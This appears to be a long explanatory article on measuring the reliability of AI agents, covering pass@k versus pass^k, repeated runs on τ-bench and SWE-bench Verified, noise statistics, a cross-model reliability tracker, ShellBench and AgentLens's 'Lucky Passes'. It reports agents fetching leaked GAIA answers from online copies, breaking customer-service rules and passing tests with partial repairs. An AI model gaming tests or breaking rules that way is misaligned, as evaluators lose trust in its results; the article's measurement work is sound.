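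For each of agent B's tasks, there are 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs. All three runs succeeded in 35 of these groups, so pass^3 is 35/120. At least one run succeeded in 119 of them, so pass@3 is 119/120. Agent A scores 1 on seven tasks and 0 on three on either measure.

| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Agent B | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.29 |

When k is 1, both formulas reduce to c/m, the ordinary success rate. For larger k, a reader can't calculate their values from the published score. For example, cubing 70% gives 34%, less than half of agent A's true pass^3.

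pass@k is useful when somebody can recognize a good attempt. A programmer with thorough tests can throw away four bad patches and keep the fifth. But pass@5 on SWE-bench overstates what five attempts are worth to a user who has no such tests. pass^k is more relevant when every attempt has consequences, such as when an agent issues refunds.

### τ-bench and the origin of pass^k

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench*, a customer service benchmark with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent talks to a customer simulated by GPT-4, uses functions to look up and change the company's records, and must follow a written policy.

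In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The grader checks that the final database shows the return of the bottle and no other change, and that the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The conversation can otherwise take any course. To make sure each task has only one correct outcome, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks it rarely or never completed for mistakes.

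When the evaluators repeat a task, the records, the policy and the customer's aims stay the same, and only the wording of the conversation varies. In 2024, the best agent, GPT-4o, solved 61.2% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, like agent B, its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.612 to the eighth power). GPT-4o was therefore between the two imaginary agents. It solved some tasks almost every time and many others only sometimes.

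The airline results are weaker evidence because Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists known faults in the grading or instructions of 24 of the 50 tasks. A wrong answer key can make a good agent fail a task every time, which makes its results look consistent.

Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, corrects many of the original tasks and adds tasks set in a bank with about 700 internal documents. GPT-5.2 had the highest success rate on the bank tasks, about 25%, which rose to only about 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) reports that reliability on these tasks fell sharply over repeated trials. According to Sierra, some models with lower scores were much more consistent than those with higher scores.

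### 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, Bjarnason and colleagues published a study of 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They tested Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further in coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from the French company Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, the model's recommended setting and zero. Each of the twelve configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times.

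The table gives the average score over ten sweeps, followed by the standard deviation in percentage points:

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
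| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of the ten sweeps were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. This gap tends to grow with more sweeps, so the standard deviation is the better measure to apply to other studies, though it also depends on the agent and the tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points is not universal and advises evaluators to measure their own.

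Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores steadier. The standard deviation was higher in four of the six pairs and the same in the other two. Ten sweeps give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this doesn't prove that a temperature of zero makes scores vary more, but evaluators can't use it to avoid repeated runs. The zero setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development, tested another model at temperature zero and found that 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed from pass to fail or the reverse between two identical runs.

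Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated what five attempts would achieve at the recommended temperatures:

| Agent | All five succeed (pass^5) | One run (pass@1) | At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the share of tasks on which some of five runs would succeed and others fail. That share is 37.4% for DeepSWE-preview and 27.1% for Devstral-2. DeepSWE-preview's single-run score is 34.4%, but it can fix about half of the bugs in at least one of five runs and fewer than one in six in all five.

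The largest gain from extra attempts was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero. That brought its pass@5 to about 60%, close to the 63.8% it scored with a single attempt in nano-agent. R2E-Gym, the less suitable scaffold, apparently lowered the model's score in large part by making it less consistent, since it could still find many of the repairs given enough attempts.

### How identical runs diverge

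Once two runs differ by a single token, the model continues each from a different text, and the first difference usually comes very early. In nano-agent, half of the pairs of DeepSWE-preview runs had diverged by the fifth token at the recommended temperature, and by the 56th at temperature zero. Runs can diverge even at temperature zero because of small rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on how the server groups its requests.

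Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on a Django task. The agent had to add a method to `Paginator`, the class that splits long lists into pages. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent guessed the file's path and searched only there. It found the right file but inserted the new method in the wrong place, which caused a syntax error. In the second run, it searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

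Devstral-2's runs also diverged early, yet it solved about half of the tasks in all five attempts, so the example doesn't show that early divergence usually matters. Two runs can take different routes to the same repair, especially if the bug is easy to find. Early divergence is most dangerous when the agent could take either a good route or a bad one that it can't easily get back from.

### When the total is steadier than the tasks

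An agent's score can stay almost the same from run to run while the list of solved tasks changes, because new successes offset new failures. Yang and colleagues saw this in 2024 when they ran SWE-agent with GPT-4 six times on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The scores ranged only from 17.33% to 18.67% (52 to 56 tasks), but across the six runs the agent solved 98 tasks at least once.

Those six scores were also closer together than one should expect. If the agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, and the runs are independent, the standard deviation of a sweep's score is

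σ = √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + p_N(1 − p_N)) / N

Tasks the agent solves half the time add the most to this sum, and tasks it always or never solves add nothing. The average of p(1 − p) over all tasks equals pass@2 minus pass@1. For SWE-agent that is 23.89% − 17.94% = 5.95%, so σ is √(0.0595/300), or about 1.4 points. The six scores had a standard deviation of only 0.49 points, probably by luck. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends calculating the variation from the results on individual tasks because the spread of a few totals can be quite inaccurate.

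### Repeated runs with newer models

The three models in the 60,000-run study were mid-sized or open-weight, and none was among the strongest available. Newer models can also give mixed results when the tasks are hard for them. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (November 2026) ran models including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 three times on each coding task. The agents succeeded all three times in 16.2% of cases, failed all three times in 60.9%, and had mixed results in 22.8%. So in more than half of the cases where an agent solved a task at least once, it also failed that task at least once.

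In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimization problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three runs, but only 14 in all three. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding work beyond fixing issues, reports that scores fell by a factor of two to three when tasks had to be solved in all three runs (pass^3) rather than at least one (pass@3). Many tasks can have inconsistent results even when the average score barely changes. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on 32 coding scenarios. The model's quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, yet half of the scenarios had mixed results.

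Some models' scores vary more between runs than others'. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending web applications, the standard deviation of the grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. These figures are rough because each model had only three runs, but the difference is large enough to suggest that one model's error bar shouldn't be used for another.

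An agent's runs can differ widely without changing its success rate. In SaaS-Bench, Shi and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times on a task that began with a complaint to a human resources department and continued in other business applications. Although the applications started from the same state each time, the model earned 0 of 28 points in one run, 6 in another and 19 in the third. No run completed the task, so a pass/fail grader would record three failures, and both pass@3 and pass^3 would be 0.

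On an expense claim that involved three applications, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.80 in its only reported run, which ties Qwen's first run and beats its third by 0.70. Shi and colleagues chose this task to illustrate the problem, and the average effect was smaller. For the four models they tested repeatedly, taking the best of three attempts on each task raised the average partial score by about 8 points.

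### Another 500 tasks would also change the score

Repeating a sweep shows how the score varies on the same tasks. It can't show how the score would change with another, equally good set of tasks. Wang calls the first kind of variation prediction noise and the second data noise. Together they make up the total uncertainty of a score P from one sweep of N tasks, which has a standard error of

√(P(1 − P) / N)

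A score of 70% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points, which can come from the choice of tasks or from variation between runs. If Agent A solves the same tasks every time, it will score exactly 70% in every run of the benchmark, but it might easily score 68% or 72% on another 500 bugs. Agent B has a 70% chance of solving each task, so its uncertainty comes entirely from variation between runs, and a new set of tasks wouldn't matter. Averaging nine runs of the full benchmark would cut B's standard error to about 0.7 points but wouldn't reduce A's.

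Most people read a SWE-bench score as a guide to how an agent would do on other bugs, so data noise matters to them. Someone who only wants to know how the agent does on these 500 tasks can ignore it.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks helps, because a hard set of tasks lowers both scores. Wang analyzed many pairs of models and found that when each model attempts every task once, the standard error of the gap between their scores is usually about the same as the standard error of one score. For agents scoring around 70% on SWE-bench Verified, a gap therefore has to reach about 4 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A 2-point leaderboard lead based on one attempt per task is weak evidence that the leading agent is better.

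Wang also found that prediction noise usually causes most of the uncertainty in such comparisons. For two versions of one model on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about one-sixth of the standard error from variation between runs. In such cases, repeated runs can remove most of the uncertainty.

More sweeps can't always show that a new version of an agent is better. Suppose that, on a benchmark of 500 tasks, the new version always solves 20 that the old version always failed, and always fails 10 that the old version solved. It gains exactly 2 points in every sweep. The standard error from the choice of tasks is still 1.1 points, so the gain just misses significance at the 5% level as evidence that the new version would do better on other bugs. Extra sweeps can't reduce that error because they repeat the same tasks.

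### How many sweeps does it take to detect a 2-point gain?

For the simpler question of which agent is better on the same 500 tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many sweeps evaluators need. If the true gain is Δ and each agent's scores have a standard deviation of σ, the number of sweeps per agent is

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With σ at 1.5 points, the median in their study, detecting a 2-point gain requires 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 2)² = 8.8 sweeps, which rounds up to nine. Detecting a gain half that size requires four times as many sweeps.

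| True gain | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine sweeps of each agent come to 9,000 runs. With one sweep each, evaluators would have only about a 16% chance of detecting the 2-point gain, and the weaker agent would score higher roughly one time in six. A single sweep is enough to detect a 10-point gain, so the jump from 2% to 95% on SWE-bench is clear without repeated sweeps. Scores near 100% also have less room to vary. At 95% on 500 tasks, σ can't be much more than 1 point if the runs are independent.

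Published comparisons often use more than one sweep but fewer than nine. *SWE-Edit* (2026) reports a gain from 69.9% to 72.0% on SWE-bench Verified, based on three sweeps of each agent. It notes that the gain is much larger than the standard deviations, one of which is 0.0 because all three sweeps gave the same score. Three equal scores can easily occur by chance. If each agent's true standard deviation were 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference would be 1.2 points, and the gain would not be statistically significant at the 5% level.

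Some evaluators already repeat their runs. Terminal-Bench 2.1's leaderboard requires at least five trials of each task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026), and *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* gives the average of five sweeps with a 95% confidence interval. *Lita* (2025), which presents a lightweight coding scaffold, instead reports the highest of four runs on SWE-bench Verified because scores vary even at temperature zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between sweeps, picking the best of four adds about 1.5 points to the expected score without any change to the agent.

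## Have agents become more reliable as their scores have risen?

Repeated runs show how consistent an agent is at one point in time, but tracking change requires testing older and newer models in the same way. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* for 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Success rates rose steadily, while reliability improved only a little.

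The study takes its idea of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers define it as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit agents, because nobody can list the conditions an agent will meet, and "failure" is ambiguous when an agent gets the right result by breaking a rule. They instead measure four properties that recur in safety standards: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

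### Twelve measures of reliability

Each of the twelve metrics runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in the same proportions |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same sequence |
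| Consistency | Resources | Whether cost, time and number of calls stay the same between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate when tools sometimes break, divided by the normal rate |
| Robustness | Environment | Success rate with changed data formats and tool names, divided by the normal rate |
| Robustness | Prompt | Success rate with reworded instructions, divided by the normal rate |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
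| Predictability | Discrimination | How often the agent is more confident about a success than about a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations that occur |

Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

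(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. It is 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if exactly half succeed. Of the two imaginary agents that both score 70%, agent A always solves the same tasks and gets 1. Agent B solves every task 70% of the time and gets (1.4 − 1)² = 0.16. With only five runs per task, as in the study, B would look steadier than it is, because short series often turn out unanimous by luck. Its measured value would average about 0.33.

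An agent that fails a task every time is also perfectly consistent on it. The consistency metric is only partly independent of the success rate, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent that solves either 95% or 5% of its runs must score at least 0.81 on consistency, while one that solves 50% can score anything from 0 to 1.

Earlier preprints of the study miscalculated outcome consistency, an error that outside readers noticed. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its results, the old formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five runs scored the same as three in five. The corrected scores are 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three. Outcome-consistency figures from the preprints therefore aren't comparable with those in the final version.

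The predictability metrics use the agent's rating of its own confidence, from 0 to 100, after it finishes a task. Suppose an agent gives a rating of 70 every time and succeeds on 70% of its tasks. Its calibration is perfect, but its ratings don't help a user decide which results to check. Its discrimination is 0.5, no better than chance. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

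The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still look excellent.

### Faulty answer keys and leaked answers

The study tests agents on 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and each have one short correct answer. It also uses tasks from the airline part of τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

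The study keeps only the 26 airline tasks that a 2025 review by Cuadron and colleagues had verified. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for these tasks lists the kinds of fault that ruled out the others. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and some required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy. Other tasks were too vague, or asked for bookings on dates that had already passed.

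Dropping the faulty tasks raised every agent's success rate and improved almost every agent's predictability. An agent that handles a booking correctly and reports high confidence appears overconfident if a faulty answer key gives it a 0. Consistency didn't reliably improve.

Before the final version, the team found three ways agents could get at GAIA's answers. The folder with each task's files also held the answer, file paths revealed that the task came from GAIA, and copies of the whole benchmark were online. In many runs the agent had gone straight to one of these copies. The team removed the answers and the revealing paths, and blocked the common sites that hosted copies.

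### How much reliability improved

Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench over the 24 months but barely rose on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's small set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, while the open web gives agents many more ways to fail.

The tracker also publishes combined scores for the 15 agents. Splitting them by success rate gives these averages:

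| | Seven agents above 60% | Eight agents below 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 73% | 40% |
| Overall reliability | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Consistency | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Predictability | 0.80 | 0.60 |

About two-thirds of the gap in overall reliability comes from predictability, and a higher success rate alone can raise the predictability score. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on every task. Its Brier score is 0.51 if it solves 40% of the tasks and 0.83 if it solves 80%, even though its ratings don't distinguish the tasks it solves from the ones it fails.

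However, the overall reliability scale makes gains look small, because even the lowest-scoring agent, which solves only 16.7% of its tasks, gets 0.69. The highest score is 0.87, which is 58% of the way from 0.69 to a perfect 1. The best success rate, 80.0%, is 76% of the way from 16.7% to 100%, so reliability still lags, but by less than it appears from the raw scores.

### Similar actions in a different order

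Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low for all models, but the tracker's figures are more mixed. The four agents with the highest success rates also have the highest outcome consistency, from 0.81 to 0.87. The agent that solves 16.7% of its tasks is next at 0.80, so it must fail most of the others every time. The remaining ten agents range from 0.55 to 0.73. This pattern is not surprising, because the formula gives higher values to agents with very high or very low success rates.

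Smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models know more ways to approach a task, so their runs differ more. But in June 2026 the three most consistent agents on Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* page solved 34.7%, 20.0% and 28.1% of the tasks, so repeated failure probably explains part of their consistency. One bug in the GAIA scaffold, since fixed, made agents fail every task that involved an Excel file. Such failures lower the success rate but count as perfect outcome consistency on those tasks.

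Agents also tend to choose the same kinds of action in each run but take them in a different order. A coding agent might always read files, edit them and run tests, but sometimes run the tests first. In the tracker, scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for action mix and from 0.58 to 0.78 for action order. Some gap is inevitable, because runs with the same order must have the same mix, but not vice versa. The two metrics also use different formulas, so the size of the gap means little. The varying order matters most to anyone who has to audit or undo the agent's work.

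### Broken tools and reworded requests

Most agents appeared to cope well with technical faults. The test software gave each tool call a 20% chance of a simulated fault, usually a timeout, a server error or a message that the agent had made too many requests. More than half of the agents in the tracker have a fault robustness of 1.00, which means the faults didn't lower their success rate.

However, the test is milder than it sounds. According to the published code, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The share of calls that end in an error the agent can see is therefore

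0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2%. In a run with 20 calls, there is a 65% chance that the agent never sees an error. The high scores are thus weak evidence that agents handle broken tools well.

Changes to data formats also did little harm. In one example from τ-bench, the flight database returned "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00" and called a field `flightNumber` instead of `flight_number`. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that real systems change in more ways than this.

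Rewording the instructions had a larger effect. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Prompt robustness in the tracker ranges from 0.76 to 0.96, with a median of 0.87. The median agent loses about one in eight of its successes when the user phrases the request differently.

Most of the stronger models handled the rewording well on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. A slightly misread request on τ-bench still leads to one of a few possible tool calls, while on GAIA it can lead the agent to run a different web search, and every later step then builds on the misunderstanding.

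The rewording sometimes changed how hard a question was. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. If other versions lost information, some of the measured sensitivity would come from the paraphrases and not from the agents. Still, users also leave things out, so a company that relies on an agent can't assume that every request will resemble the benchmark's.

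### Confidence and rule-breaking

Newer models, especially Anthropic's, are better at estimating how often they succeed. They have improved less at discrimination, which is the ability to tell which of their results are wrong. The agent with the highest success rate in the tracker, 80.0%, has a discrimination score of only 0.54.

This limits a common plan for using agents, in which a company accepts the results the agent is confident about and has people check the rest. On τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance for deciding which results to accept. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

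The newest models also broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the rules included verifying customers' identities and getting permission before cancelling a booking. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, identified the violations and rated their severity. The study includes no human check of GPT-4o's verdicts, so the direction of the trend is more trustworthy than any single safety score.

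### Does reliability need its own score?

The difference between agents like A and B still matters because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They accept that the difference would disappear if agents became perfect, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent.

The objection is strongest for benchmarks that agents have nearly solved. Once agents solve 95% of SWE-bench Verified, their outcome consistency can't be low, so measuring it separately adds little. But evaluators keep replacing such benchmarks with harder ones, on which success rates fall back to the middle of the scale. In that range, two agents with the same score can differ most in consistency.

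Consistency isn't always desirable, either. A brainstorming tool that suggests the same ideas every time isn't very useful, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can weight the metrics or leave some out. This is reasonable for the individual metrics, but it weakens the case for the overall score, whose equal weights aren't chosen for any particular user. The objection applies more to the order of an agent's actions than to its outcomes, since few customers would want a refund to depend on which run they got.

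The study's main weakness is its narrow range. It doesn't include SWE-bench, WebArena or TheAgentCompany, so its findings may not apply to code repair or office work. It tests only one scaffold per benchmark. It has only 26 airline tasks, so a single task can change the score by almost 4 points. In late November 2026, the newest models in the tracker were still GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from April or May.

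### ShellBench and the models of late 2026

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models on 100 everyday tasks, built from patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. For each task, such as checking a bill or choosing a restaurant, the agent worked in a folder of files, some of them outdated or misleading. The median folder held 188 files. Twelve models ran in five scaffolds at three levels of effort, with three attempts at each task. One model didn't run in one of the scaffolds, so the total was 53,100 runs.

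On average, agents succeeded in 44.4% of single runs. They solved 61.2% of tasks at least once in three runs (pass@3) but only 28.2% in all three (pass^3). For GPT-6 Astra, the model with the highest score, the figures were 62.5%, 75.1% and 48.8%, so it had mixed results, succeeding in some runs and failing in others, on 26.3% of tasks. If p is the chance of solving a task in one run, the chance of mixed results in three runs is 3p(1 − p), and outcome consistency is 1 − 4p(1 − p). Astra's outcome consistency is therefore about 0.65, compared with an average of 0.56 for all agents.

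| Model | One run succeeds | All three succeed | Chance that a success is repeated twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 76% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 19.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 45% |

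The last column is the third divided by the second, which gives the chance that the other two runs succeed if one does. Models with higher scores are also more dependable by this measure, although a higher success rate tends to raise the figure by itself. Comparing models with similar scores avoids that problem. Meta's Muse Wonder Full is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on single runs, but Opus succeeds three times in a row more often. GPT-6 Luna also succeeds three times in a row more often than DeepSeek V4 Pro, despite a lower single-run score. All the ShellBench runs date from November 2026, so they can't show a trend over time.

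The agents may be steadier than these figures suggest. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) acknowledges that some of the variation may come from the judge. The judge for 90 of the 100 tasks was GPT-6.1 Sol, itself one of the 12 models, and it graded each run only once. When Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

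The grading is also strict, because a run must meet every criterion to pass. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 runs chose the right place, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed solely because the answer didn't name the files behind the decision, which the user had asked for. An agent that always chooses the right restaurant but only sometimes names its sources would therefore pass some runs and fail others.

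ShellBench also shows why testing a single scaffold is a limitation. Across all the models, the scaffold had little effect on the average score. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all three runs on 54.7% of tasks in Codex and only 37.7% in Claude Code, so a study's conclusions about its reliability could depend on which of the two it used. The OpenClaw Foundation, which led the work, makes one of the five scaffolds. Its scaffold came first, but by a negligible 0.01 points.

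Agents with higher success rates didn't always behave more safely. Gemini 4 Carbon had the fourth-highest success rate but broke a safety criterion in 20.6% of its runs, compared with 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of these violations reflect unfinished work, because a run that leaves no files fails every criterion. Without such runs, the figures are 15.8% and 9.1%. Some criteria also penalize omissions, such as a plan that leaves out who will collect a child from school. Even so, of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% failed a safety criterion.

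## What do successful runs look like from the inside?

The two invoicing agents both passed, one after six orderly steps and the other after eleven guesses at the same line. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for the same contrast in 1,136 passing runs on SWE-bench Verified. (The study that ran GLM-5.1 on 32 coding scenarios is a separate work with the same name.) They concluded that the agent had reached a working repair through poor work in 10.7% of the runs, which they call Lucky Passes.

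### How AgentLens scores a run

The runs come from eight OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, all using the OpenHands scaffold. Sahoo and colleagues started with 60 tasks and kept the 47 that had at least five passing runs. That left 1,815 runs, of which 679 failed.

A program first labels every action as exploration (searching and reading), implementation (editing source files), verification (running tests or checking an edit) or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). An agent may open a file to look for the bug or to check its own repair, so the label also depends on what the agent has already done. Opening a file counts as exploration at first, but as verification once the agent has edited that file. A text search always counts as exploration. To test the labels, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 actions. They reached a consensus on 192, and the program's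 labels matched theirs on 93.8% of those.

The program then merges five passing runs of the same task into a reference graph. Each point in the graph is an action. Two actions count as the same if, for instance, they read overlapping lines of one file or run equivalent searches. Runs that begin alike share a path, which splits where the agents took different approaches, so a new run can follow any of several known routes. The graph never includes the run being scored.

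Finally, the program compares the run with the graph and gives it a quality score from 0 to 100:

quality = 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × stages + 0.12 × workflow + 0.10 × alignment + 0.10 × outcome

Coverage measures the share of the best-matching route that the run contains. Stages measures the share of the route's kinds of work that the run matches at least once. Workflow compares the order of those kinds of work in the run and the route, and alignment compares the individual actions and their order. Every passing run scores 100 on outcome, so passing is worth ten points.

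Coherence rewards steady progress from exploration through implementation to verification:

coherence = 100 × F / (F + B) × (1 − R / T)

Here F is the number of moves forward to a later kind of work, B the number of moves back, R the number of blind retries and T the total number of moves from one step to the next. An agent that explores, edits and tests without going back scores 100. One with six forward moves, two backward moves and four blind retries among twelve moves scores 100 × 6/8 × 8/12 = 50.

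A passing run is Ideal if its quality score is at least 70, Solid from 47 up to 70, and Lucky below 47.

### The five kinds of Lucky Pass

Of the 1,136 passing runs, 229 were Ideal (20.2%), 785 Solid (69.1%) and 122 Lucky (10.7%). Sahoo and colleagues sorted the Lucky runs into five kinds:

| Kind | Runs | Share of Lucky runs | Average steps | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | 34.4% | 35.6 | Repeated or circled through attempts until one worked |
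| Incomplete implementation | 41 | 33.6% | 12.1 | Made what looks like a partial repair, which the tests accepted |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 15.6% | 3.2 | Found a repair quickly and stopped without checking it |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | 12.3% | 15.5 | Solved the task in a way missing from the graph |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 4.1% | 50.4 | Kept searching long after it could have stopped |

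GPT-4.1 produced all five cases of excessive exploration. In one Django task, it made a one-line repair, and the tests passed at step 43. It then continued for another 57 steps, repeatedly listing the same directories.

Blind retries occurred in 39.3% of Lucky runs and 44.5% of Ideal runs. Where they occurred, they wasted an average of 11.4 steps in a Lucky run and 2.7 in an Ideal one, so agents in Ideal runs tried something else much sooner after a failure. The paper's main text gives these averages per instance, but its appendix defines them per run.

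### Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

The share of Lucky runs varied greatly between models, none of which is among today's strongest:

| Model | Runs that passed | Average quality of passing runs | Lucky share of passing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 66.2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 67.4 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 56.7 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 56.1 | 19.4% |
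| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 54.7 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 58.3 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 59.2 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 63.4 | 4.1% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had one Lucky Pass in 196 successes, and it was a valid alternative. Its successor, Opus 4.6, had 35 in 187. Of these, 17 were minimal and unverified, including six from a single scikit-learn task, and five were brute force. The newer model's high rate therefore reflects skipped checks far more than blind guessing, and a developer might reduce it by having the scaffold run the tests before accepting a patch.

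GPT-4o had the third-highest quality score but the lowest pass rate, so orderly work isn't enough to solve a task. Sahoo and colleagues found the same quality ranking on the 22 tasks that all eight models had solved at least once, so GPT-4o's high score doesn't seem to come from solving only easy tasks. On these tasks, the Lucky rates were 0% for Opus 4.5 and 17.5% for Opus 4.6. They also rebuilt the graphs without any runs from the model under test, in case models were benefiting from comparison with themselves. Most scores fell by a few points, but GPT-4o was still third and Opus 4.6 still sixth.

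### Were the Lucky runs lucky?

The quality score measures how orderly a run is and how closely it resembles other successes. It doesn't measure whether the agent would fail if it tried again, though the name suggests that the agent probably would.

The boundary between Solid and Lucky is also somewhat arbitrary, because it comes from a different score. Sahoo and colleagues built that score from four similar components, choosing the weights that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot set of 278. They rounded the best cutoff, 46.4, up to 47 and applied it to the quality score, which has other components and includes ten points for passing. The cutoff at 70 is a convention. With the rebuilt graphs, the overall Lucky share was 8.3% instead of 10.7%. The large differences between models are more trustworthy than either figure.

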